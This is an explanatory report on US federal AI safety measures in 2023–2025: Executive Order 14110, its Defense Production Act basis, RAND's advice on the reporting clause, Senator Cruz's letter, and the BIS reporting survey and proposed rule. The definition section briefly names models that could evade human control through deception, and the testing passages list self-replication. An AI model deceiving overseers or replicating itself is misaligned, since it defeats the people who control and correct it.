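# US Executive Action on AI Safety in 2024 and the Influence of Outside Advisers

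## Executive Order 14110 and the powers it relied on

In 2024 President Joe Biden's administration took three steps on the safety of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. On 29 August the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), a testing body inside the Commerce Department, announced agreements that gave it access to new models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers of ChatGPT and Claude. On 11 September the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce agency that runs export controls, published a proposed rule that would have required developers of very large models to report to the government. On 24 October Biden signed a National Security Memorandum on AI, which gave federal agencies tasks and deadlines. The rule and the memorandum carried out clauses of *Executive Order 14110*, which Biden signed in 2023. The Commerce Department announced the institute two days after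 he signed the order.

- 30 October 2023: Biden signs Executive Order 14110.
- 1 November 2023: The Commerce Department announces the US AI Safety Institute.
- 28 January 2024: The order's 90-day deadline for compulsory reports from developers falls due.
- 26 July 2024: The 270-day deadline falls due for testing guidelines and for a draft of the memorandum.
- 29 August 2024: The institute announces its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.
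- 11 September 2024: BIS publishes the proposed reporting rule.
- 24 October 2024: Biden signs the National Security Memorandum on AI.
- 20 January 2025: Donald Trump takes office and revokes the order.

These measures came from the executive branch because Congress had passed no law on advanced AI. The closest statute, the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, coordinated federal research and defined AI in law but placed no duties on developers. In July 2023 the White House had obtained voluntary safety commitments from seven companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. To impose binding requirements, the president needed an existing statute that gave him power over private firms.

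### What the order contained

Stanford researchers counted 150 requirements in the order for Stanford HAI's *By the Numbers*, and they ranged from visas for AI researchers to the labeling of synthetic images. Most fell on the government itself. In AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), an entry in a public catalogue of AI law, the editors class the order as applying mainly to government and not to the private sector. The clauses behind the measures of 2024 all sit in section 4, and several of them turn on one defined term, the "dual-use foundation model". The definition has these elements:

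- "trained on broad data": the developer fed the model material from many fields, not one narrow collection such as chest X-rays.
- "generally uses self-supervision": the model learned by predicting missing or upcoming pieces of raw data, without people labeling each example.
- "contains at least tens of billions of parameters": parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, also called weights, so this is a minimum size.
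- "applicable across a wide range of contexts": the same model can write code, answer medical questions and draft letters.
- "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit, high levels of performance" at tasks that seriously endanger security, the economy, or public health or safety.

The danger in that last element is that a model might, for example, make it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automate powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. A model with safety filters still meets the definition, since users may find ways round them.

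An outsider can check a model's data, size and breadth, but a developer learns whether a model has dangerous skills by testing it after training. Biden's order required reports earlier than that, from any company "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" a potential dual-use foundation model. Officials therefore needed a criterion that companies could calculate in advance. Until Commerce set its own, the order used provisional thresholds, chiefly 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training. It set a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which fits the definition badly because few people would call such sequences broad data. Covington, a Washington law firm, warned in the week of the signing that it remained unclear how the government would decide which models qualified.

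Section 4.2 required developers to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected training from sophisticated attackers, who held the model weights and how the weights were guarded, and how the models performed in red-team tests, which are structured attempts to find flaws or dangerous capabilities. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and total computing power. Until official testing guidance existed, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication. Covington read the section as also requiring companies to run the tests, although the text mentions only the results. The section did not give the government power to block a model's release.

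The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement and standards agency, was responsible for the guidance. Section 4.1 gave it 270 days to write guidelines for red-team testing, begin work on benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, and help provide places to run the tests. The Department of Energy was to build its own tools for nuclear, biological and chemical risks. NIST's testing guidelines did not cover AI inside national security systems, such as military and intelligence networks. For those systems, section 4.8 gave the president's national security adviser and the White House deputy chief of staff for policy 270 days to draft a memorandum on how the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies should adopt AI safely and what to do about adversaries' use of it.

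Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced an AI safety institute, which Section 4 does not mention, on 1 November 2023, during the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. She placed it inside NIST, where it could take up the testing work that the order had just assigned. NIST's standards are voluntary, and no statute gave the institute a right to access any company's models. In February 2024 Raimondo named Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser who had worked on the order, as director. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025.

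### How firmly each instrument binds

An executive order is a president's written instruction to the executive branch. Agencies must follow it as far as the law and the money Congress has provided allow, and section 13 of Executive Order 14110 repeated both limits. Under the same section, the order created no right that a private party could enforce in court, so nobody could sue under it over a missed deadline. An order can bind a private company only if a statute or the Constitution gives the president that power. In the 1952 *Youngstown* case, the Supreme Court struck down President Truman's seizure of the steel mills because neither did. The next president can revoke an order with a signature on the first day in office, as Trump did with this one. Congress can override an order by statute, and courts can block one that exceeds the president's power.

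A federal rule binds companies with the force of law. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency ordinarily publishes a proposed rule, takes written public comments, answers the significant ones and publishes a final version with its reasons. This commonly takes a year or more. Repealing a final rule requires the same steps and reasons that will survive a lawsuit, so a new president cannot do it quickly. Congress can act faster against a recent rule, because the Congressional Review Act of 1996 lets a simple majority in each chamber, with the president's signature, strike it down within a limited window. A proposed rule lacks these protections. The one that BIS published in September 2024 was not binding, and the agency could drop it by not finalizing it.

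A national security memorandum is also a presidential instruction, and it binds agencies as an executive order does. Justice Department lawyers advised in 2000 that a presidential directive's legal force depends on its substance, not its title. Unlike with an executive order, the president need not publish a memorandum and can keep parts of it secret. A successor can cancel or replace it immediately. It does not directly bind companies, though agencies can write its requirements into their contracts.

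The institute chose to deal with OpenAI and Anthropic through memorandums of understanding, which record what two parties intend to do and are normally not legally binding. Either side can leave, at once or after whatever notice the text requires. The agreements are quick to make because officials need no comment period, and the agency does not need power over the company because the company has agreed.

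### The Defense Production Act

To impose the reporting duty, Biden invoked the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in September 1950, early in the Korean War. The original act had seven titles, or sets of powers, and Congress let four of them lapse in 1953, including price and wage controls, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the three that remain. Title I allows the president to require companies to put government orders first. Title III provides loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production. Title VII contains definitions and various other powers.

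Covington noted that the order named no section of the Act, and judged that the most likely basis was a section in Title VII, codified at 50 U.S.C. § 4555. That section entitles the president to obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", to require reports and record-keeping, to inspect books and premises, and to take sworn testimony. In 2003 Congress added a sentence confirming that the power extends to studies of how well American industry can support the national defense. BIS conducts such surveys on the president's behalf. The president can use the section without a declared emergency, a shortage or a government contract, which made it a convenient basis for a new duty on AI developers.

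Before using this power, the president must issue regulations ensuring that officials define the scope and purpose of an inquiry, and that no federal agency or other responsible body already has adequate data. Information that a company asks the government to keep confidential stays confidential unless the president finds that withholding it would harm the national defense. A person who willfully refuses to comply risks a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both, and a court can order compliance and punish defiance as contempt. The fine is trivial for a company that spends tens of millions of dollars on a single training run, but prison and contempt are serious penalties. The section lets the government collect information, but not demand a safety measure or halt a release.

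Other powers would have served less well. For cloud computing, Biden used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, relying on an emergency that President Obama had declared in April 2015 over malicious cyber activity. The act requires an emergency with a foreign source, so it could cover foreigners who rent American computers to train models but not an American company training its own model at home. NIST could only ask firms for reports. The Federal Trade Commission can order firms to file them, but it is an independent agency, and Biden's order only encouraged it to consider using its powers to protect competition.

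Whether the Defense Production Act authorized section 4.2 is debatable. Section 4555 covers "any person" and lets the president judge what information is necessary, and officials could reasonably say that they cannot assess an AI industry's value to defense without knowing what its models can do and whether a foreign spy could steal them. But Congress wrote of *studies*, while section 4.2 called for reports "on an ongoing basis" about safety tests and fixes, which looks more like supervision. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, complains that administrations of both parties have used the law under an "ever-expanding definition of national defense". He is criticizing subsidies to favored industries, but the complaint could easily be applied to section 4.2. No court settled the matter before Trump revoked the order.

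The revocation did not change the Defense Production Act, so a later president could use it for AI again without asking Congress, provided that the Act is still in force. Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it. Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least 53 renewals since 1950 and a lapse in October and November 2025. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft of 2 August, moved the expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026. Trump signed the resulting stopgap law on 2 September, according to Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (2026), and invoked the Act for oil production on 22 October, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*. A House committee voted 41–0 in April 2026 for a bill that would extend the Act to 2031. The Act's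 information power may outlast the rest, because its own wording keeps it in force for two years after the Act ends, but the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) does not list it among the sections exempt from expiry.

### Evidence that an adviser shaped a policy

Many outsiders advised the government on AI in these years, including staff at the research organization RAND, who advised on the order while officials were drafting it. Evidence that someone gave advice is not enough to show that it changed the result. Four kinds of evidence would help show this: the advice came first, the text matches it, the adviser had access to the drafters, and the result would probably have been different without the advice.

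Dates are most useful for ruling out claims of influence, because advice that arrived after officials had settled a clause cannot have shaped it. Earlier advice may not have been unique, since by the autumn of 2023 many groups had published recommendations on AI, and several of them recommended the same things.

Shared wording is stronger evidence that a paper influenced the order when the wording is unusual. The order takes its definition of AI word for word from the National AI Initiative Act. Finding the same definition in a think-tank paper would not show that the paper influenced the order, because both would have copied the statute. The same unusual number, or the same odd list of dangers in the same sequence, is much harder to explain by a shared source.

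Access can mean a meeting, a chance to comment on a draft, or a position in the agency. It shows only that an adviser had an opportunity to influence policy. In the order, Biden told agencies to take account of the views of industry, academics, civil society, labor unions and foreign allies, so consultation alone was ordinary. Officials also ignore much of the advice they hear. The best evidence of influence would be a record of who saw which draft and what changed afterward, but governments seldom publish that.

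The hardest and most important thing to establish is what would likely have happened without the advice. The order's cloud-computing clauses illustrate the difficulty. They required Commerce to propose rules under which providers would make their foreign resellers check customers' identities. Covington pointed out that a January 2021 executive order had already given Commerce a very similar task, which had produced only a preliminary notice. Anyone who pressed for identity checks in 2023 was therefore asking for something officials already wanted. The clause on reporting foreign customers' AI training runs was new, so advice could have mattered more there.

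Companies may likewise have been willing to accept testing for their own reasons, and security officials may have wanted reports on powerful models regardless of what any think tank recommended. Nobody can observe what would have happened in 2023 without the advisers, so their influence can only be judged in terms of probability, and that judgment can differ for two parts of the same clause. For example, an adviser might have had no effect on whether a reporting duty existed but still have supplied the number that triggered it.

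## RAND's advice and the order's reporting clause

The order set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations, a figure that Jason Matheny, the president of RAND, had used in testimony to Congress four months earlier. RAND is a nonprofit research organization that has worked for the US government for 75 years. In 2023 it managed four federally funded research centers, three of them for the Defense Department. RAND is the best-documented outside adviser on the order, because Matheny and his colleague Jeff Alstott gave Congress written recommendations on four dates before Biden signed it.

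### Four testimonies in 2023

On 8 March, in *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, Matheny (2023) suggested eight actions to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. Most concerned the government's own preparations, such as gathering more intelligence on foreign AI developers, hiring private experts for short periods and spending more on defense against biological weapons. In the two related to regulation, Matheny suggested that officials consider a regulatory framework for AI and consider tracking where high-performance computing hardware goes and what its owners do with it. He did not name a statute or a threshold.

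Six weeks later, on 19 April, Matheny (2023) was much more specific. In *Artificial Intelligence*, he told a Senate Armed Services subcommittee that the government should "use Defense Production Act authorities to require companies to report" large computing clusters, training runs and trained models. His examples of "large" were more than 1,000 AI chips, 10²⁷ bit operations and 100 billion parameters. He also wanted Defense Department contracts to require cloud companies to check every customer's identity before a large training run, and AI developers to screen their customers and guard their models against theft.

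On 22 June Matheny (2023), in *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, repeated the reporting proposal to the House Science Committee with two changes. He left out the Defense Production Act, perhaps because the April hearing had been about what the Defense Department could do and this one was about the whole government. He also changed the threshold from 10²⁷ bit operations to 10²⁶ "operations", which was probably not a tenfold cut because the units seem to differ. Matheny did not define a bit operation, but if he meant an operation multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles, then one operation on 16-bit numbers, a common format for training, counts as 16 bit operations. The April threshold would then be about 6 × 10²⁵ ordinary operations, slightly lower than the June one.

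Matheny also asked in June for risk assessments before training and for safety evaluations and red-team tests before release. He argued that a major AI accident could set the American industry back, as nuclear accidents had set back nuclear power, and that safety standards had helped American aircraft, cars and drugs win customers' trust.

Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, testified on 19 September to a Senate subcommittee on emerging threats. In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, Alstott (2023) argued that the government needed to oversee hardware, training and release, because nobody can stop a model spreading once its developer publishes it online. He was mainly worried about biological weapons. He said that existing models could help nonstate actors cause a pandemic, but his written testimony cites no evidence for this strong claim. His six recommendations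 went further than Matheny's. They included an independent review that could hold back an unsafe model, which he compared to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches.

### The testimonies beside section 4.2

The Biden administration's clause is most like the April and June proposals in what companies had to report. It differs in most of the numbers and in how far it would have gone beyond reporting.

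| Subject | RAND's recommendation | Section 4.2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | April: "Defense Production Act authorities". June and September: no statute named | "in accordance with the Defense Production Act" | Matches April |
| Computing clusters | April and June: report those above 1,000 AI chips. September: above 10,000 | Report location and total power of those able to perform 10²⁰ operations per second | Same duty, different measure, much higher threshold |
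| Training runs | April: report above 10²⁷ bit operations. June: above 10²⁶ operations | Report "ongoing or planned activities", provisionally above 10²⁶ operations | Matches June; the order adds plans |
| Trained models | April and June: report those above 100 billion parameters | Report who holds the weights; the definition starts at "tens of billions of parameters" | Same subject, lower size |
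| Protection from theft | April and June: security requirements in federal contracts | Report the protections in place | Disclosure replaces a requirement |
| Testing | June: assess risks before training, test before release | Report the results of red-team tests | No deadline tied to release |
| Cloud customers | April and June: identity checks on all customers, through federal contracts | Proposed rules on foreign customers | Narrower, with a different legal basis |
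| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | No separate threshold | Provisional threshold of 10²³ operations | Absent from RAND's list |

Nvidia's H100, the leading training chip of 2023, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so the order's cluster threshold of 10²⁰ operations a second corresponds to about 100,000 H100s. That is a hundred times Matheny's figure and ten times Alstott's, so the threshold did not come from these testimonies. At its theoretical maximum speed, a cluster that size would finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in under 12 days. Alstott's 10,000 chips would need about four months, which is a realistic length for a training run, and Matheny's 1,000 would need more than three years. The order thus exempted clusters on which a company could train a reportable model, though the company would still have had to report the training.

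Matheny used 100 billion parameters as a trigger for reporting. The order uses tens of billions of parameters only as part of a definition, and its provisional reporting trigger depends on training computation alone. The order's trigger is arguably better designed, since a developer can make a small model very capable by training it for longer.

### Did the order adopt all six of Alstott's recommendations?

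Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, made the strongest claim about the order's text. In a letter to Matheny dated 13 September 2024, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published, he wrote that the order "captures all six of the policy recommendations" in Alstott's testimony. The list below gives each recommendation and what section 4 did about it.

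1. Alstott wanted owners of clusters above 10,000 chips to report them, secure them, and check the identity of anyone running a very large computation. Biden required the reports. He set no security standard for clusters and limited the planned customer checks to foreigners.
2. Alstott wanted developers of models above 10²⁶ operations to maintain security against theft and leaks during and after training. Biden used the same number but required developers only to describe their security.
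3. Alstott wanted an independent assessment of whether a model threatened national security, with tests throughout training and the option of holding a model back. Biden required companies to report their own test results. He also asked the Department of Homeland Security to evaluate AI's potential for misuse in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and to recommend how to regulate such models, which left the harder question for later.
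4. Alstott wanted a safe harbor, meaning legal protection for companies and agencies that share safety problems with one another. Section 4 has none. The closest provision set up an advisory board on AI and critical infrastructure, whose subjects included incident response.
5. Alstott wanted gene-synthesis companies, which make DNA to order, and makers of the machines that do it to verify their customers' identities. Biden told the White House science office to write a framework that would "encourage" providers to screen orders, including screening of customers.
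6. Alstott wanted compulsory screening of any synthetic fragment above a threshold, such as 50 base pairs, for its potential to cause disease. The order's framework was to cover dangerous sequences, but the order names no length. Agencies that fund life-science research would require their grantees to buy from companies that followed the framework, so the pressure on the companies was indirect.

Section 4 therefore dealt with five of the six subjects but adopted none of the six recommendations in full, so Cruz's claim is roughly true of the topics but false of the policies. Biden left out the proposal that would have given the government the most power over developers, the option to hold back a model, and Cruz's claim does not account for this.

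The comparison is also weak evidence of influence because Alstott testified only 41 days before Biden signed, when drafting of such a long, multi-agency order was probably well advanced. If RAND staff were already advising the drafters, Alstott may have been repeating in public what he had recommended in private, or recommending what he knew officials were considering. The similarities would then show that he and the drafters were in the same discussion, but the testimony might have changed nothing. Matheny's proposals of April and June are better evidence because they came earlier.

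### What RAND did during the drafting

According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Matheny told staff at an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed" the latest export controls and an important executive action that the White House was due to take the following week. If the date is right, he must have meant Executive Order 14110, which was signed shortly afterward.

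According to Cruz's summary of a mid-December 2023 Politico article, Alstott and other RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4. A RAND spokesperson said that RAND had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023), another summary of the Politico article, quotes the spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, as saying that RAND does research and then shares it with policymakers. It also says that RAND helped to draft "the final documents", but this claim is stronger than the one Cruz attributes to Politico and should probably be discounted.

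RAND's two accounts are modest, and both speakers may have shaded them. A chief executive addressing his staff is inclined to stress their importance, and a spokesperson answering a critical article is inclined to play it down. Both accounts agree that RAND advised on the order before Biden signed it. Cruz went further, writing that Matheny had "openly admitted" that RAND assisted in the drafting. But the remark quoted by the Washington Examiner was made in an internal meeting, not openly, and the word "informed" does not mean that RAND helped write the order.

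Politico's account, if accurate, matters more, because submitting text is a much closer form of involvement than submitting a report. But the account does not specify which text. Section 4 covers subjects ranging from testing guidelines and cloud computing to gene synthesis and the plan for a National Security Memorandum. RAND's staff could have written much of the biosecurity language, on which Alstott had detailed proposals, and little of the reporting clause.

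Personal ties to the Biden White House help explain RAND's access. Matheny worked there from March 2021 to June 2022, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Alstott had also worked there, at the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Matheny had recruited Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown University scholar, to help with the administration's AI policy under a temporary staffing arrangement. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed the law and the ethics rules and had taken direction only from Biden and his senior aides.

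### Open Philanthropy's grants and the Cruz letter

Much of the criticism of RAND concerned its funding. Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025) gave RAND two grants in 2023, worth $16 million in total. The grant-maker is financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The first grant, of $5.5 million, came in April (Good Ventures, *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*, 2023). It paid for a training program in technology policy and a fund for research to help policymakers with emerging technology and security. The second, of $10.5 million, came in October (Good Ventures, *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*, 2023). It supported the same program and fund, as well as RAND's graduate school and a new center for research on China.

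Matheny could spend both gifts at his discretion. Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, recommended them, and Open Philanthropy classed them as funding for work on potential risks from advanced AI. It later gave RAND gifts of $2.5 million, $5 million and $6 million, according to its own list.

None of the gifts' stated purposes is a reporting rule, and the dates do not suggest that the gifts led to one. In March, before the first gift, Matheny had already recommended tracking AI hardware. The second gift came in the month Biden signed the order, too late to have paid for much of the advice. The gifts more likely increased RAND's capacity to give advice. A discretionary fund for policy-relevant research lets an organization hire people who can answer a question from the White House within days, which few groups could do on AI in 2023.

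Open Philanthropy said that Matheny's earlier work, including in the White House, had impressed it. The Washington Examiner, which is critical of these networks, acknowledges that donors often support people who already agree with them. So the grants probably made existing views more effective without changing them. Choosing whom to fund is still a form of influence, since a donor with different concerns, such as jobs or copyright, could have built up a different group of advisers.

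Besides raising the grants, Cruz's letter accused RAND of having close ties to companies that would gain from the order and of helping the administration censor Americans online. To support the censorship charge, he cited Homeland Security contracts from 2021 and 2022 for research on misinformation, and a RAND report on policing false information in virtual worlds. He argued that the order continued this work by making companies submit tests of how well their models met the government's "woke" safety standards.

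Section 4.2 gives that reading little support. Companies at first had to report test results on four subjects, and only one of them, influence over real or virtual events, is vague enough to include political persuasion. The order's definition of red-teaming mentions "harmful or discriminatory outputs", but the clause set no rules on what a company's model could say.

The charge that the clause protected established companies is also weak. Cruz wrote that officials would monitor every company developing or even considering an AI model, but he left out the threshold. Alstott described that threshold, 10²⁶ operations, as several times larger than any AI system yet made. In 2023, the reporting duty would therefore have fallen on the few companies rich enough to attempt a training run that large, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and not on their smaller rivals.

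Cruz's claims about personal ties were better supported, but one of his main facts was out of date. He wrote that Matheny "is" one of the five members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, citing the company's September 2023 announcement, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which names Matheny among the five initial trustees. But a reader's comment under the essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* reproduces a later notice in which Anthropic said that Matheny had stepped down in December 2023 to avoid potential conflicts with RAND's policy work. Cruz wrote nine months after that departure.

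The correction helps Matheny less than it might seem, because he was a trustee while Biden's staff were finishing the order. Anthropic said the trustees have no financial interest in the company, but they elect a growing share of its board, eventually a majority. The head of an organization advising on rules for AI developers therefore had a formal role in governing one of them. There is no evidence that this affected RAND's advice, and the clause imposed duties on Anthropic. It was still a conflict of interest that outsiders would reasonably want to know about, and Anthropic gave much the same reason for his departure.

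Cruz asked RAND to explain its role in drafting the order, name everyone who had advised the government on it, and list its federal grants and contracts on AI or misinformation. He set a deadline of 27 September 2024. As a member of the minority party, he could not issue a subpoena on his own, so RAND was free to decline. A full answer to his first two questions would be far better evidence than the testimonies, especially if it included the drafts.

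### Other possible sources of the clause

RAND's advice passes two of the four tests of influence, because Matheny proposed compulsory reporting under the Defense Production Act six months before the order and RAND's staff had access to the drafters. The results of the other two tests, which concern the wording and what would have happened without RAND, differ between parts of the clause.

The voluntary commitments of July 2023 are a more likely source for the testing part of the clause than RAND's advice. In them, companies promised to test new models with particular attention to four dangers before turning to social harms such as bias. The four were easier access to biological and similar weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities, the use of tools and control of physical systems, and self-replication. The order lists nearly the same four subjects for red-team results,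 in the same sequence. None of the four RAND testimonies contains such a list. Alstott named bioweapons, cyberweapons, nuclear weapons and "progressively more general intelligence". The companies also promised to protect unreleased model weights and to share information about risks with governments, which covers another part of what section 4.2 made them report. Officials very likely started from the commitments and made reporting on them compulsory. RAND may have advised on the commitments too, but the resemblance to its testimony is not evidence of that.

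The order's threshold exactly matches RAND's, but the number is a natural one to choose. Regulators who wanted to cover the next generation of models and spare the existing ones needed a figure above the largest model of 2023, and 10²⁶ was the next power of ten. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues from universities, research institutes and AI companies, also gave 10²⁶ operations as an example of a threshold. Matheny had given Congress the same number two weeks earlier, but both figures may have come from the same conversations among specialists. The number was current among specialists that summer, so the match does not show who gave it to the White House.

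The choice of statute is more distinctive, because Matheny named the Defense Production Act when few people were discussing it as a way to regulate AI. But officials had few other laws to choose from, and a government lawyer told to make the July commitments mandatory would probably have considered this one within days. Matheny's proposal quite possibly gave officials the idea of making reports compulsory, which may have been a larger contribution than naming the law.

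The duty to report computing clusters is the part that RAND's advice most plausibly influenced. Officials could not have taken it from the companies' July promises, which included nothing about clusters. The duty also covered anyone who acquired a large enough cluster, whether or not they developed AI. Matheny had raised hardware tracking in March and proposed compulsory reports on clusters in April and again in June, and Alstott put the proposal first on his list in September. However, academics had also written about monitoring computing power, and the order's threshold was ten to a hundred times higher than RAND's. RAND may have persuaded officials to include the duty but failed to persuade them about its scope, or officials may have consulted someone else about the number.

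RAND's influence is hardest to separate from that of White House staff. Several of them had worked with Matheny and presumably shared many of his views before he testified, so they might have written a similar clause without hearing from him again. The Trump administration's 2026 order on advanced AI offers a rough comparison. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some of the order's tasks resemble those in Biden's, and that the administration seeks early government oversight of the most capable models by voluntary means. An administration hostile to Biden's order thus came to want something similar, though three years later, when models were far stronger. This suggests that security concerns alone could have led to some kind of federal scrutiny of these models, and that the advisers of 2023 had more influence on whether it was compulsory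 than on whether it happened.

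## The compulsory survey and the proposed reporting rule

BIS first put the reporting duty into effect on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's 90-day deadline, by sending companies a compulsory survey. This was the quickest method available. The bureau already surveyed American industry under the Defense Production Act and had the White House budget office's approval to do so, so it did not need to write a new rule.

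### The January survey

BIS reported in the Federal Register (2024) that it had sent the survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, dual-use foundation models. Thea D. Rozman-Kendler, the Commerce official who oversaw such work, told a House subcommittee in May that the survey also covered providers of computing clusters (*Statement of Thea D. Rozman-Kendler*, 2024). BIS did not name the recipients or say how many there were in either place. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were the obvious candidates.

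BIS has not published the answers either, and the Act keeps them confidential. Some of the questions can be inferred from the complaints of SIIA (2024), a trade association for software and information companies. SIIA later asked BIS to revisit its benchmarks for models' general performance and its questions about tests for dangerous capabilities. It also asked officials to stop concentrating on whether a company would "pause" development, and to recognize that outside evaluators seldom decide whether a model is fit for release. BIS had apparently asked about all four subjects, which suggests it wanted to know how companies made safety decisions as well as how their models scored.

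BIS wrote in September that it had collected the information, so some recipients did answer. It is unclear what officials did with it. Rozman-Kendler said the answers would inform safety and security standards for advanced models, and that these standards would encourage people to adopt the models.

This was an unusual use of an old tool. Rozman-Kendler counted more than 60 industry assessments and 150 surveys over 38 years, on subjects from textiles to satellite imagery. Most asked about employment, finances, production and research, but they could still lead to regulation. A 2010 assessment of counterfeit electronics led to Senate hearings and then to changes in how the government buys and tests components. Bullock (2024) pointed out in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organization, that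 BIS had assessed the AI industry once before, in 1994.

### Who would have had to report

A single survey goes out of date quickly in an industry where companies change their plans within months, and the order had called for continuing reports. The rule BIS proposed on 11 September 2024 would have required regular reporting by adding a section to its regulations on industrial surveys.

The duty to report fell on "covered U.S. persons", which BIS defined as American citizens and permanent residents, any individual in the United States, and any organization formed under American law, including its foreign branches. Universities and research centers counted too. Steptoe (2024), a law firm, noticed that BIS had not mentioned subsidiaries and inferred that they were not covered. A subsidiary formed in Delaware would itself have been an American organization, so the gap concerned subsidiaries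 incorporated abroad. An American company could perhaps have trained a model through one of these without reporting it.

Either of two activities would have triggered the duty, if a company was engaged in it or planned it within six months:

- conducting any training run that used more than 10²⁶ operations;
- acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a computing cluster with network links faster than 300 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum above 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training.

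BIS also set two counting rules, each of which could have changed a company's figure by a factor of about two. Companies had to count a multiplication followed by an addition, the step neural networks repeat most often, as two operations. They also had to state a cluster's maximum speed "without sparsity", meaning without the gain chipmakers advertise for skipping calculations that involve zeros.

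BIS kept the order's interim training threshold, the same figure that RAND's president had given Congress in June 2023, but changed the definition of a cluster. The order's definition covered machines in a single data center with links above 100 gigabits per second. Chaudhry (2024) quoted it in *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, written for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with large-scale risks. BIS required faster links, a change that Mayer Brown pointed out to clients in *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024). This exempted many older clusters, since systems built on Nvidia's 2020 chips commonly used 200-gigabit links and their successors used 400. BIS also dropped the single data center requirement, which could have widened the definition to include several sites joined by fast connections.

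The order set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained primarily on biological sequences, which BIS put off to a separate survey. In its *Comment on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, Encode Justice, a youth movement on AI policy, identified a problem with the word "primarily". A model whose training data was 60 percent biological would count as primarily biological, but a model at 40 percent would not, even if it had been trained on twice as much data overall and so had learned from more biological data.

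BIS wrote in the preamble that the requirements were for dual-use foundation models, but under the rule's text, computation alone triggered them. A company that trained a weather model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have had to notify BIS and then answer questions about dangerous capabilities that the model almost certainly lacked. A developer that built a dangerous model with less computation would not have had to notify BIS.

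BIS was less clear about how to add up computation. It defined training to include later stages, such as fine-tuning, as well as the first long run, but did not specify whether a company should combine them. If a developer used 8 × 10²⁵ operations on the first stage and 3 × 10²⁵ on later ones, the total would exceed the threshold but no single stage would. The trade group CCIA complained in its *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) that the definition was unclear and asked for a list of exempt activities.

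BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology companies. Citing Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large models, BIS said the training threshold was higher than the computation used for "all or virtually all models in use" at the time. Within months, in February 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 3, which Epoch later estimated had taken roughly 4 to 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, above the threshold. In 2025 Epoch also projected that about ten models would pass 10²⁶ by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. The number of reports would therefore have grown quickly unless BIS raised the threshold, as the order allowed.

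### One developer's year

A cluster at the limit of 10²⁰ operations per second needs about 11.6 days to perform 10²⁶ operations at its theoretical maximum. Real training runs achieve much less, because chips wait for data and for one another. At 35 percent of the maximum, the same run takes about 33 days, so the owner could finish two runs and most of a third between quarterly notices.

Suppose the rule had been in force in 2025. A developer expects to receive a cluster with a maximum of 1.5 × 10²⁰ operations per second in June, and plans to start a training run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations on 1 August. At 35 percent of the cluster's maximum speed, the run lasts 44 days.

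- 15 April: The developer emails its first notice. This covers the next six months, so it includes both the cluster and the August run.
- 1 May: BIS sends its questions. The developer has 30 calendar days to answer, until 31 May.
- 10 June: BIS tells the developer that its answers are incomplete. It has 14 days to submit a corrected version, until 24 June.
- 1 July: BIS asks it to clarify two answers. It has seven days, until 8 July, unless BIS grants an extension.
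- 15 July: The developer sends its second notice, and another set of questions follows.
- 14 September: The training run ends.
- 15 October: The third notice covers the finished run. The developer has nothing else planned.
- 20 October: The company changes its mind and decides to train another model of the same size. It starts on 1 November and finishes on 15 December.
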